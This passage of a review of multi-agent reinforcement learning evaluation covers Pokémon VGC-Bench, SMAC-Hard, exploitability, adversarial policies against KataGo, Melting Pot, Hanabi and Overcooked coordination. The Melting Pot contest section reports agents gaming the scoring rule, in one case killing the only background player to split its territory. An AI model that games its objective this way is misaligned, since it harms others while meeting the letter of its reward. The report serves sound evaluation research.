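| 20 | Random line-ups | – | – | 192 h | 192 h |
| 20 | Three phases | 72 h | 48 h | 24 h | 144 h |
| 40 | Random line-ups | – | – | over 480 h | Did not converge |
| 40 | Three phases | 144 h | 48 h | 144 h | 336 h |

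With 20 heroes, random line-ups took a third longer but still worked. With 40, the baseline was 400 rating points below the target after 480 hours. Under the usual Elo formula, a player that far behind wins about 9% of games. The target was the rating of an agent trained with only ten heroes. The larger pools included all ten, so this comparison also resembles VGC-Bench's performance test.

The three-phase method took 2.3 times as long to train agents for 40 heroes as for 20, while the number of possible pairs of line-ups rose about 4,600-fold, from 47 million to 214 billion. Training time evidently doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of configurations. Most line-ups resemble others, and an agent that has learned to play the heroes can handle combinations it has rarely or never trained on.

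These results are relevant to the explanations for VGC-Bench. In Honor of Kings, lack of practice can't fully explain the baseline's weaker play, because the three-phase agent converged with less computing time than the baseline had already used. A small network is also an unlikely cause if the baseline used the same final network of 17 million parameters, since that network could evidently learn the skill when trained in a better order. The students also ended up only marginally weaker than their teachers, so a network about twice the size of one teacher could learn from four of them with little loss of strength. The baseline seems to have lacked a stable start. When all the line-ups are introduced at once, each hero's allies and opponents keep changing before the agent has learned to play any of them.

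The same may not hold for VGC-Bench, where the clone already provides such a start. The benchmark's eleven baselines also don't include distillation, so its tables don't show whether a 64-team agent distilled from specialists would do better than one trained on all the teams together.

The Honor of Kings agent showed no sign of being much weaker against people after training with the larger pool. The 20-hero version won all 30 of its games against professional teams, and the 40-hero version won 40 of 42. If the two versions were equally strong, both losses would fall in the longer series about a third of the time. The 40-hero version also won 97.7% of 642,047 games against top-ranked public players. But the humans had to pick from the same 40 heroes, out of 101 then in the game, so these games tested heroes the agent had practised.

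### An experiment to separate the explanations

The cleanest design would keep the method fixed (say, clone-started self-play), use the same nested teams and seeds as VGC-Bench, and change one thing about the 64-team agent at a time. There are three informative changes:

- Train it 64 times as long, for about 321 million timesteps, so that it gets as many battles with each team as a specialist does.
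- Give it a much larger network and the original number of timesteps.
- Train 64 specialists, one per team, and distil them into a single network of the original size.

Each explanation predicts a different pattern in the specialist's 69.8% win rate on the shared team, if the explanation is the main cause:

| Change | Too little practice | Network too small | Conflicting strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
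| 64 times the training | Gap closes | Gap remains | Gap narrows slowly, if at all |
| Larger network | Gap remains | Gap closes | Gap may narrow |
| Distilled specialists | Gap closes | Gap remains | Gap closes |

The answer is probably a mixture, so partial changes in several rows would not be surprising. Two reference points would make the size of each change easier to interpret. An untrained clone would give the floor, and a second specialist, trained on the same team with a different random seed, would give the ceiling, which should be close to 50%. The distilled network would take about as much training as the longer run, because 64 specialists at about 5 million timesteps each also come to 321 million.

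Every version would also have to play the generalisation test. A network distilled from 64 mirror-match specialists might close the gap on the shared team and still be worse with unseen teams than the ordinary 64-team agent, since its teachers never faced a team other than their own. In that case, a benchmark that reported only shared-team results would favour the agent that generalises worse.

### Pokémon agents with thousands of teams

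Other Pokémon projects have trained on far more than 64 teams. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (Grigsby, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents Metamon, which learns from more than a decade of human battles, with teams the players chose themselves. The battles are in the singles format, where each player has one Pokémon on the field. Showdown's logs record battles from a spectator's view, so the researchers first reconstruct what each player could see. They then train large Transformers on the reconstructed battles with offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded games without playing new ones.

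*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) extended this work with a dataset of 4 million human demonstrations, 18 million battles generated by agents, and over 200,000 teams inferred from human replays. The 30 released agents range from small recurrent networks to Transformers with 200 million parameters. The strongest are competitive with top human players on Showdown's ladder, where opponents bring their own teams, but are not yet superhuman.

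The ladder ratings of Metamon's successors are good evidence that an agent can play many teams well. These agents have to handle the whole range of teams on the ladder and still get near the top players, so variety alone doesn't make strong play impossible. But the ratings don't show how much variety weakens play, because the successors also trained on far more battles than VGC-Bench's agents and, in some cases, used very large networks. The ratings combine the effects of all three. A comparison with an agent of the same size, trained on the same number of battles but with only a handful of teams, would be more informative.

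The results don't carry over directly to VGC either. Singles players choose among about nine actions per turn, whereas a VGC-Bench agent has to choose a pair of actions, one for each active Pokémon, from a list of 107 entries, many of them illegal at any given moment. In singles the opposing team is also largely hidden at the start, so an agent has to work it out during the battle. VGC's open team sheets make it easier to recognise a matchup and harder to attribute a loss to missing information.

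Yu's VGC agent also trained with hundreds of teams, but it never played a VGC-Bench agent, so its results can't be added to the tables as a fifth column. Angliss and colleagues have put their pre-trained models online, so anyone whose agent can play under the same rules can compare it with them directly. That agent would need to beat the 64-team agent on the 72 held-out teams and match the specialist on the shared team.

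## How is an agent tested against opponents it has never met?

VGC-Bench's generalisation test uses new teams, but every opponent is an agent from the same project, trained in much the same way. To test only how an agent handles a new way of playing, an experimenter has to keep both teams fixed and change only who controls the other side. In the Honor of Kings tests, each new opposing hero came with its own script, so the hero and the way it was played changed together.

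The two main ways to test an agent against new players are to average its results over a pool of opponents and to train an opponent specifically to beat it. An agent that wins 80% of games against each of nine opponents and 10% against a tenth has an average of 73%. That average depends on who is in the pool. It would be 80% without the tenth opponent and 45% with eight more like the tenth. Training an opponent avoids this problem by searching directly for the one the agent does worst against, but it is harder to carry out.

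### New scripts for the same army

SMAC's enemy is nominally StarCraft II's built-in AI at its "very difficult" setting. In a test for *SMAClite* (2023), a simplified copy of SMAC, agents that acted at random earned the same rewards at every difficulty setting, to at least ten decimal places. The enemy units instead follow a single order in the map file to advance towards a fixed point and attack whatever they meet.

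*SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes how agents exploit this order. On the map 3s5z_vs_3s6z, if enemy units meet nobody, they walk to their destination and get stuck there. Many trained teams win by hiding first, then killing the enemies one at a time.

Deng and colleagues then varied the enemy's behaviour on a map where 10 marines fight 11. One script attacked the nearest unit and another attacked the weakest. In a third condition, the enemy used one of the two scripts, chosen at random for each battle. QMIX and MAPPO won nearly every battle against either script alone. After the same 2 million steps of training against the random mixture, QMIX won 36.88% of battles and MAPPO won 39.38%.

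A wounded marine should retreat if the enemy's script targets the nearest unit, but step forward and draw fire while the others shoot if it targets the weakest. A team that always assumed the first script would win almost every battle against that script, and so about half of all battles. Both algorithms scored below 50%, so neither had learned even this crude policy, and their low scores probably reflect slow learning more than a limit on what is possible. On the same map in the finished benchmark, with five times the training, QMIX reached 68% and MAPPO 57%.

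That experiment let agents practise against the mixture. For a zero-shot test, Deng and colleagues trained agents against SMAC's default enemy and then had them fight SMAC-HARD's new scripts, which they produced with the help of language models. On 12 of the 23 maps, none of the four algorithms tested won a single battle. The agents that had practised against the new scripts show how much of this was avoidable:

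| Map | QMIX, practised with new scripts | QMIX, default enemy only | MAPPO, practised with new scripts | MAPPO, default enemy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | 96% | 4% | 64% | 5% |
| MMM | 99% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| so_many_baneling | 96% | 0% | 88% | 0% |
| 3s_vs_3z | 99% | 34% | 99% | 41% |
| 3s_vs_4z | 79% | 75% | 99% | 45% |
| 3s_vs_5z | 34% | 53% | 94% | 54% |
| 2m_vs_1z | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

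The zeros on MMM and so_many_baneling are real failures to generalise, at least for QMIX, which could win almost every battle after practice. The zero on 2m_vs_1z is a floor effect, since no algorithm won there even with practice.

The three maps with stalkers against zealots are the exception. Deng and colleagues argue that the harder maps force agents to learn kiting (retreating and shooting in turn), which works against any script. On the easiest map, a team can beat the default enemy by simply attacking. The results only partly fit this explanation. MAPPO's zero-shot win rate rises with difficulty, but QMIX's is highest on the middle map, and HAPPO, another of the four algorithms, won 37% of games on the easiest map and none on the other two.

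A handful of scripts is still a small pool of opponents. *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022) modifies SMAC so that researchers can train both armies at once, and *StarCraft+* (2025) has learning algorithms fight each other in pairs or in mixed groups. *SLICR* (Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) extends SMAC-HARD with opponents trained by several algorithms. It also distinguishes finding one strategy that works against every opponent from finding a good response to each opponent. The second is easier, but the agent has to work out during the game which opponent it is facing.

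### Best responses and exploitability

A best response to a policy is the opponent that does best against it. Exploitability measures how well that opponent does. In a game that favours neither side, using the average result $V$ from the first section, the exploitability of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\pi).$$

Exploitability is 0 if no opponent can do better than break even and 1 if some opponent always wins. A rock-paper-scissors player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, has an exploitability of 0.25, because the best response, always playing paper, wins 50% of games, draws 25% and loses 25%. A player who chooses all three equally often has an exploitability of 0.

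That perfectly balanced player would also only break even against someone who always plays rock. A pool of excellent opponents can therefore miss an obvious weakness, because strong players don't necessarily exploit a particular opponent's mistakes. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from Leduc poker, a tiny version of poker. The trained agent was slightly more exploitable than a player who acted at random, but a nearly perfect player won only about 30% as much from it as a best response would have.

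Computing an exact best response means going through the whole game, which is impossible for large games. Timbers and colleagues train an approximate one instead:

1. Freeze the agent. Its policy no longer changes, so from the other side of the board it is just part of the environment.
2. Train a new policy, the exploiter, against the frozen agent by ordinary reinforcement learning. Timbers and colleagues also let the exploiter search ahead, using the frozen agent's own policy to predict its replies. In games with hidden cards, the exploiter can infer which hands are likely but does not see the real one.
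3. Measure how often the exploiter wins. When the measurements come from many points in training, the highest is the estimate.

The exploiter's result is only a lower bound on how exploitable the agent is, because the formula takes the maximum over all opponents and the exploiter is just one of them. If the exploiter wins 100% of games, the agent can clearly be beaten consistently, but a 55% win rate could mean either that the agent is hard to exploit or that the exploiter was poorly trained.

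Timbers and colleagues trained an exploiter that beat an early version of their chess agent but learned nothing against later versions. They think it never won a game, so it had no signal to learn from. The later versions were far from perfect, since without search the agent's network could not beat even the lowest level of Stockfish, a standard chess program. In a simplified version of no-limit poker, where the exact exploitability is known, the exploiter found 99% of it for a random player but only 69% for a player who always calls.

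Noise can also make the lower bound too high. If a tester plays 100 games with each of 20 saved versions of an exploiter, and every version truly wins 50% of its games, the best of the 20 will typically show a win rate of about 59%. The tester can avoid this error by picking the best version and then measuring its win rate again in fresh games.

### What VGC-Bench's exploiters found

Angliss and colleagues froze the strongest agent at each number of training teams and trained exploiters against it, some starting from random weights and others from the clone of human play. Averaged over the five training seeds, the exploiters' win rate reached about 100% in almost every case, but those that started from random weights did noticeably worse against the 1-team agent than against the others.

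The 2025 version of the paper used only exploiters that started from the clone. Angliss and colleagues report that all four agents lost about 100% of games once the exploiters had trained for 3 million steps, about 60% as many as the agents had spent in reinforcement learning.

The exploiters that started from the clone don't support the abstract's statement that agents trained on more teams are more exploitable. They beat every agent about equally often, which is the same ceiling effect seen in Honor of Kings. The exploiters that started from random weights do show a difference, but it is between agents trained on one team and agents trained on several. Their win rates against the agents trained on 4, 16 and 64 teams all ended near 100%, so there is no sign of a steady trend.

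Even that difference has a simpler explanation. Every exploiter trained with the single team that the 1-team agent had used, presumably in mirror matches. This was the matchup the 1-team agent knew best, and the 64-team agent had hardly practised it. An exploiter that starts from random weights will lose nearly all its early games to the 1-team agent there, so it may have failed for the same reason as the chess exploiter. The 1-team agent did have weaknesses, because the exploiters that started from the clone found them. The experiment doesn't show how well the 1-team agent would play with any other team, though it would probably be easier to beat.

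The evidence supports a narrower version of the abstract's claim, that agents trained on several teams take less effort to exploit in the specialist's own matchup. Effort is a reasonable measure. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess player with one flaw and a player who always resigns are both maximally exploitable, but that the amount of training an exploiter needs can distinguish them.

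### Worst matchup or average matchup?

The two versions of the VGC-Bench paper define exploitability differently. The 2025 version trains a separate exploiter for each team and takes the highest result over all matchups. The 2026 version trains one exploiter for the whole set of evaluation teams and takes its average result.

With 64 teams, the gap between the definitions can be enormous. Suppose an exploiter always wins in one of the 4,096 matchups and plays exactly like the agent in all the others, so that it breaks even there. Its highest win rate is 100%. Its average win rate is

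$$\frac{1}{4096}\times 100\%+\frac{4095}{4096}\times 50\%\approx 50.01\%.$$

The experiments used one team, so there was only one matchup and the two definitions gave the same number. For the 64-team agent, however, one matchup with a 100% loss rate is enough to make it completely exploitable under the 2025 definition. Under the 2026 definition, with all 64 teams in the evaluation set, the same result guarantees only the 50.01%.

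The highest result cannot fall as the set of teams grows, so agents evaluated on more teams will tend to look more exploitable even if they play equally well. It also counts an unfair matchup as a weakness of the agent. The average avoids both problems because the two sides draw from the same teams, but its exploiter has to learn to play every team, which VGC-Bench's agents struggle to do. A poor result may therefore reflect the exploiter's weakness more than the agent's strength. Reporting a separate result for each of a few teams, including some that the specialist never played, would be more useful than either measure.

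### Superhuman Go programs lose to weak players

Go has no team choice, so it can be used to test whether an agent that is strong on average is also strong against its worst-case opponent when every game starts from the same position. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacking agent could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. It trained only against frozen copies of KataGo, facing stronger copies as it improved.

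The first exploiter won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It did this by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the scoring rules favoured the exploiter. Training the exploiter took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule to prevent KataGo from passing too early, and the exploiter lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

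A newly trained exploiter found a more serious weakness in KataGo. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture. The exploiter won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. Even with 10 million positions per move, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. Training the exploiter took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

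This exploiter loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied its games and used the same strategy without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

KataGo's developer responded by starting some of its practice games, 0.08% at first, from positions in which the attack was under way. The original exploiter then won none of 50 games against a new version that searched only 32 positions per move. But after more training against the defended program, the exploiter won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move.

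Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to break three defences: later versions of KataGo with more of this practice, nine alternating rounds of training an attacker and a defender, and a new program built on a transformer instead of KataGo's type of network. They trained new attackers against each:

| Defence | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
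|---|---|---|
| Practice on attack positions (December 2023) | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on attack positions (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, final attacker from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games in the third row won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096 positions per move. But most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring, which a human beginner can learn to avoid. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play causes this weakness, because an agent that only plays an equally strong opponent with the same blind spots has little reason to explore such positions.

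This means that the number of teams can't be the whole reason VGC-Bench's agents are exploitable. It also means that a benchmark can't test robustness by running one saved exploiter against every new agent. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack is easy. Researchers who know the saved exploiter could train their agent to beat it without making the agent any harder to exploit in a new way, so the benchmark has to train a new exploiter against each agent.

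### Is the test too harsh?

An exploiter that trains for 3 million steps plays about 300,000 battles, at about ten decisions per battle. No tournament opponent gets this much practice, since a person who spent ten minutes on each battle would need more than five years of nonstop play. Most players also face an agent only a few times and never play a frozen version of it, so a 100% loss rate against an exploiter is weak evidence of how the agent would do in its next tournament.

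However, people can find weaknesses much faster than exploiters do. Strong players adapted to the VGC agent within a short series, and in Go, once one player had found a weakness, others could copy the method. The risk is greatest for agents whose weights are public, as VGC-Bench's are, because anyone can practise against them privately for as long as they like.

A better test would limit how much the exploiter practises and report the exploiter's win rate after, for example, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 battles. An agent that loses to an exploiter with 1,000 battles of practice has a weakness that a dedicated human rival could find, while one that withstands an exploiter with 100,000 is probably safe in ordinary play. The exploiter's starting point also matters, because one that starts from the clone of human play is more like a human opponent than one that has to learn the rules of Pokémon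 from scratch.

Limiting the exploiter's training budget would also reduce the computing power the test needs. Timbers and colleagues needed 68 specialised chips for a day to train one exploiter. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster alternative called MADRID, which trains no opponent and instead searches for game situations in which an agent plays badly. However, finding these situations doesn't show whether an opponent could actually steer a game into them.

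VGC-Bench's exploiter test is too lenient in one respect. Its exploiters had to use the team they were given, but a real rival who had studied the agent could also bring a team built to beat it.

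## How is an agent tested with teammates it has never met?

Agents in VGC-Bench never have to cooperate with an unfamiliar teammate, but agents in SMAC, Dota 2 and many other team games may have to play alongside a person or an agent from another training run. Researchers call this problem zero-shot coordination when independently developed agents play together without having practised with each other, and ad hoc teamwork when an agent joins teammates whose policies its developers cannot inspect or change. The terms overlap, and many tests fit both.

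### Private conventions

In a zero-sum game, an agent that plays its part of an equilibrium has a guaranteed minimum average result, even against an opponent that learned a different equilibrium. Cooperative games offer no such guarantee because they can have several equally good ways to play, and two agents that follow different ones may score nothing together.

Suppose two players each see the same five red buttons and earn 1 point if they press the same one. A pair that trains together will settle on one button and score 1 every time. Another pair will do the same, but probably with another button. If training is equally likely to end on any of $n$ buttons, the average scores are

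$$\text{self-play}=1,\qquad \text{cross-play}=n\cdot\frac1n\cdot\frac1n=\frac1n,$$

so agents from separate runs score 0.2 on average with five buttons. No agent in this example plays badly. Each has learned a convention that strangers do not share.

If we add a blue button that is worth 0.8 when both players press it, agents trained by self-play will ignore it, because a red button is worth more once both players have settled on one. A player who expects to be paired with a stranger should press the blue button, because a random red button earns only 0.2 on average. That player's self-play score falls from 1 to 0.8, while the cross-play score rises from 0.2 to 0.8. A method called Other-Play produces this behaviour by shuffling the interchangeable options differently for each partner during training, so agents can't rely on a convention such as pressing the second red button. The method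 works only if the researcher knows in advance which options are interchangeable.

If the game lasts several rounds, strangers can also form a convention as they play. An agent that copies its partner's last choice will match a partner that keeps pressing the same button from the second round on, but two copying agents that start on different buttons will swap buttons forever. If both agents instead respond to a mismatch by choosing at random between the two buttons they have just pressed, and repeat their choice once they match, the chance that they match in round $t$ is $1-0.8\times0.5^{\,t-1}$, and their average score over ten rounds is 0.84. But this also depends on both agents using compatible rules for adapting.

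### Melting Pot's protocol

Melting Pot, a benchmark from DeepMind, tests agents in small two-dimensional worlds with unfamiliar companions. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, reasoned that building a new test environment by hand takes about as much work as designing a computer game, while changing the other players is much cheaper and also changes the task. The current version is that of Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, which has over 50 worlds and more than 250 tests. A test works as follows:

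1. The researcher picks a substrate, which is the physical world with its map, objects and rules.
2. The researcher trains a focal population, the group of agents under test, on that substrate. Training can take any form and last as long as the researcher likes.
3. The benchmark's designers have already trained a background population of bots, which the focal agents never meet in training. They often give these bots special rewards to produce a particular behaviour, or join several learned behaviours together with a short script. One bot, for example, cleans a polluted river only if other players are cleaning.
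4. A scenario combines the substrate with the background population and sets how many players come from each group. In resident mode the focal agents are the majority, and in visitor mode they are the minority.
5. The agents play without further training. The score is the average reward of the focal players only.

In Melting Pot, the physical world and its rules stay the same between training and testing, but the strangers, their number and sometimes the players' roles change. Of the four kinds of change in the first section, it therefore tests new behaviour by opponents and teammates, not new team configurations. Melting Pot also draws the focal players independently from their population, so a researcher cannot rely on one agent always doing the cleaning.

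Allelopathic Harvest shows what a scenario can demand. Sixteen players share a field of 348 berry plants in three colours, which they can replant. Each player earns 2 points for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. An unripe berry ripens at each step with probability $5\times10^{-6}\,b$, where $b$ is the number of plants of its colour. When nearly all the berries are unripe, an evenly mixed field produces

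$$3\times116\times(5\times10^{-6}\times116)\approx0.20$$

ripe berries per step, and a field of one colour produces 0.61. In one visitor scenario, four focal players that prefer red join twelve bots that plant green. A berry in the mixed field is worth 4/3 points on average to a player who likes red, so that field yields 0.27 points per step for such players to share out, against 0.61 for an all-green field. The visitors should therefore go along with the local custom, although they would have chosen another.

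### What the baselines and the contest found

Agapiou and colleagues tested three reinforcement learning algorithms, along with a "prosocial" version of each that shared rewards among the players during training. In most worlds the agents did better than random play but still had a lot of room for improvement. In Collaborative Cooking, Running with Scissors and Paintball Capture the Flag they scored close to random.

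In one Collaborative Cooking scenario, a random agent outscored every trained agent. The background cooks were competent, and the random agent stayed out of their way while the trained agents interfered with them. An agent's habits can thus hurt an unfamiliar partner more than random actions would. In competitive games, by contrast, a good policy seldom does worse than random play, whoever the opponent is.

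Prosocial training gave lower scores on average, but in Clean Up, the river-cleaning game, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random. The simplest algorithm came first overall, although it had come last of the three in the 2021 paper. Agapiou and colleagues attribute this improvement mainly to a component they had since added that rescales rewards. They warn against treating the results as a definitive ranking.

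Normalised scores can also make a weak agent look strong. Agapiou and colleagues rescale each result so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst is usually a random agent, and the best is usually an agent trained on the test scenario itself. In the game Coins, none of the tested algorithms learned to cooperate, but their normalised scores were high because the random agent's score is a large negative number. If it were −200 and the best score were 10, an agent that scored 0 would get (0 + 200) / 210 ≈ 0.95.

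*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest held in 2023 on four of the benchmark's worlds. Entrants had access to 22 public scenarios. The organisers held back 51 more, although for ten days entrants could see their scores on 12 of these and adjust their agents. In the final, 8 of the 23 teams beat the best earlier baseline. The winning entry used hand-written rules for each world and could tell its own agents from the strangers. Its developers had improved it by watching it play and fixing what went wrong.

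Trivedi and colleagues conclude that several strong entries had overfitted, mainly to particular worlds and to the scoring rule. The top two teams did very well in some worlds and badly in others. In one case, two focal agents killed the only background player and then divided its territory between them, which raised their score because the score did not count what happened to background players. Highly ranked teams often left the background players with low rewards, especially when the entry used hand-written rules.

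There is less evidence that entrants overfitted to the known scenarios. Eight teams beat the baseline on the 12 practice scenarios and eight did so on the full set of 51, so the entries did not collapse on unseen scenarios. But this is a weak check, because the organisers suspect the held-out scenarios were more like the public ones than they had expected. They would now rank teams world by world, make the scenarios more varied and count the effect on the other players.

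In *Beyond the high score* (2025), Tešić, Zhao and colleagues estimated how well each entry handled seven social demands, such as following a convention or returning a favour. The highest-scoring entries stood out mostly in scenarios without these demands, and some lower-scoring entries were better at following conventions and at reciprocity. The estimates are rough because some of the demands appeared in few scenarios, but they suggest that a single average score mixed cooperation with general competence. The organisers planned to use language-model agents in Concordia, a text-based simulation, for the next contest.

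### Hanabi: a perfect partner for itself

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. A team can score at most 25 points. Since a hint can carry more than its literal meaning, pairs that train together invent codes. Hanabi became a standard benchmark around 2020, and researchers soon moved from testing agents in self-play to testing them in cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs.

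Recent methods have nearly solved that test, but the scores in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) show that doing well on it is weak evidence of how well an agent plays with other partners. The paper tests two-player agents with copies of themselves, with agents from other runs of the same method, with bots trained on more than 147,000 human games, and with a community-made bot that follows written conventions used by human players.

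| Agent | Itself | Other runs of the same method | Bots trained on human games | Convention bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play (IPPO) | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Self-play with extra randomness | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions given | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, conventions given | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
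| Neural network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.3 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

Agents trained with plain self-play score almost nine points lower when paired with agents from another training run. The second method rewards the agent for staying unpredictable in training, which discourages arbitrary codes. This removes the loss but doesn't help with bots trained on human games. Off-Belief Learning trains an agent to interpret its partner's moves as if they came from a fixed reference policy, and it does much better with those bots. Agents trained with any of the three methods fail with the convention bot, which uses hints with meanings they never learned.

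For the last three rows, language models wrote programs that play the game. Each model ran its program in self-play for up to two hours and revised it. Chirra and colleagues told the models to write programs that cooperate with unseen partners, but the only feedback was the self-play score. In two of the rows, the model also received a written description of the human conventions. For the last row, they trained a neural network by self-play with an added incentive to choose the same moves as the program. The network scored more with the convention bot than that bot scores with itself (21.05), and had the highest score with the bots trained on human games.

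The results don't show that these agents work well with people, because the bots imitate human play or follow human rules, and real strangers may lack preparation like the page of conventions. The fourth row is best read as a test with true strangers, and the fifth as a test of following an agreed convention.

### Overcooked: new partners, new kitchens and people

In Overcooked two cooks share a kitchen and score by delivering soup. Researchers have used it since 2019 to test cooperation with people, at first mostly in five fixed kitchens. Overcooked V2 (2025) is harder. Some of its kitchens require partners to form a convention during the game. Chirra and colleagues ran the program-writing models on six of its layouts and compared them with published results. Averaging over the layouts gives these scores:

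| Method | Self-play | Cross-play between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 171 | −17 |
| Other-Play | 142 | 15 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 58 | 16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with a pool of partners at different stages of their own training. The agent improves a little in cross-play but loses most of its self-play score. Programs written by language models lose almost nothing when they are paired with programs from other runs. They also work with programs written by other models, and do best when both models are strong. In Yokai, a cooperative memory game, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 also had the best cross-play scores. In the nine-card version with imperfect memory, they scored 6.5 and 6.9, while pairs of people scored 5.7 over 25 games.

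The models may have done well because their training data described the benchmark. The Claude models could name all six layouts, but GPT-6 Astra could name none and still beat every older method. Both did well in two new kitchens that Chirra and colleagues designed. Models trained on similar text may also share habits that make them good partners for one another but not necessarily for anyone else. People share habits too, so this is not cheating, but it makes cross-play between language models a weaker test than it looks.

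When Chirra and colleagues instead asked for programs that maximised the self-play score, the more capable models wrote programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. A better learner is therefore also better at finding private conventions, and it avoids them only if its training or instructions discourage them.

Older methods usually trained and tested in the same kitchen. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both the kitchen and the partner. They trained six partners by self-play in randomly generated kitchens, kept early, middle and late versions of each, and used this pool to train a new agent, CECP. CECP did better than the other methods in the five standard kitchens, although it had never trained in them and most of the others had. The agents that had each trained in a single kitchen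 failed in 100 further generated kitchens.

The same study also tested the agents with people. In two kitchens, 73 participants played a short game with each of six agents in random order. CECP scored highest with them, and they rated it the most adaptable. Unlike the tests with Hanabi bots, this is direct evidence about human partners, but participants played only one brief game with each agent and were recruited from an online work platform. With more time, a partner might get used to an agent's annoying habits, or become annoyed by an agent that seemed fine at first.

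### Larger teams: two studies that seem to disagree

With more than two players, a team can mix familiar partners with strangers. *Towards Zero-Shot Coordination between Teams of Agents* (Abderezaei, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extended Overcooked to three and five cooks to test such teams, and found that training specifically for mixed teams worked better than self-play.

*PACT* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) goes further by mixing groups of strangers that are also unfamiliar with one another. The controlled agents play with two such groups, and the number of agents from each group changes from game to game. The groups have different styles because they trained with different rewards, which made some more aggressive and others more cautious. The researchers also used five learning algorithms to train them. The PACT agent infers from its own observations what each teammate is like, and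 an extra training objective helps it tell the styles apart. The final test uses groups with reward settings that never appeared in training. These are the win rates on four SMAC maps:

| Map | Best agent trained only by self-play | Best other agent trained with mixed teammates | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 stalkers vs 4 zealots | 3.6% | 9.9% | 13.2% |
| 5 vs 6 | 3.6% | 8.3% | 10.8% |
| 8 vs 9 | 45.9% | 47.7% | 51.8% |
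| 10 vs 11 | 63.3% | 60.3% | 66.8% |

The study reports an average relative gain of 21.0% over the best alternative across these maps and a predator-and-prey game. On the SMAC maps, PACT is ahead by 2.5 to 4.1 percentage points, and the relative gain is largest on the first two maps, where every agent loses most of its games. PACT's 95% intervals overlap with those of the best alternative on every map, and its interval on the largest map runs from about 57% to 77%. PACT came first on all five tasks, so its advantage is probably real, but it is small.

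Self-play did badly on the two smaller maps and almost as well as PACT on the two larger ones. On the 10 vs 11 map, it beat both rival methods that had practised with mixed teammates. The low scores on the smaller maps are hard to interpret without knowing how often the unfamiliar groups win with their own partners, because a weak teammate, unlike a weak opponent, lowers the best score any agent could reach.

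LeRoy and Kolb (2025), in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, found little benefit from practising with varied partners. They used HeMAC, a game in which observers spot moving targets and drones chase them. In ordinary self-play (IPPO), the two observers and two drones each learned their own policy. In rotation training, the partners' policies came from three learning algorithms and changed between games. They tested the team by replacing one policy with one from DDQN, an algorithm neither method had used.

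| Method | Usual teammates | With one DDQN policy |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play (IPPO) | 125 | 129 |
| Rotation training | 153 | 175 |

Rotation training scored 35% higher with the unfamiliar teammate but needed three times as many training steps in total. LeRoy and Kolb say the difference in scores is not statistically significant because the standard deviations are larger than the averages, but this doesn't show that the two methods are equally good. Standard deviations measure how much scores vary from game to game. If that variation were the only source of uncertainty, a gap this size would be significant at the usual threshold with about 106 games per method.

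The self-play agents did no worse with an unfamiliar teammate, which is the more informative result. The test was mild, since only one policy changed and DDQN is closely related to DQN, one of the algorithms in the rotation. HeMAC may also leave little room for private conventions, because flying towards a visible target is sensible with any partner. PACT's groups had learned different preferences, and a cautious group can leave an aggressive one fighting alone. Both studies' findings can therefore hold for their own games and partners, but neither settles whether practising with varied partners helps in general.

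### Who should the strangers be?

The choice of teammates can decide a test's result. In a small example from the PACT paper, an agent has two teammates, each with style A, B or C, and must choose between two actions. Action 1 is right for every pair of styles except A with C. An agent that ignores styles and always chooses action 1 scores 100% if the two teammates always share a style, but 67% if their styles always differ and the three possible pairs are equally likely.

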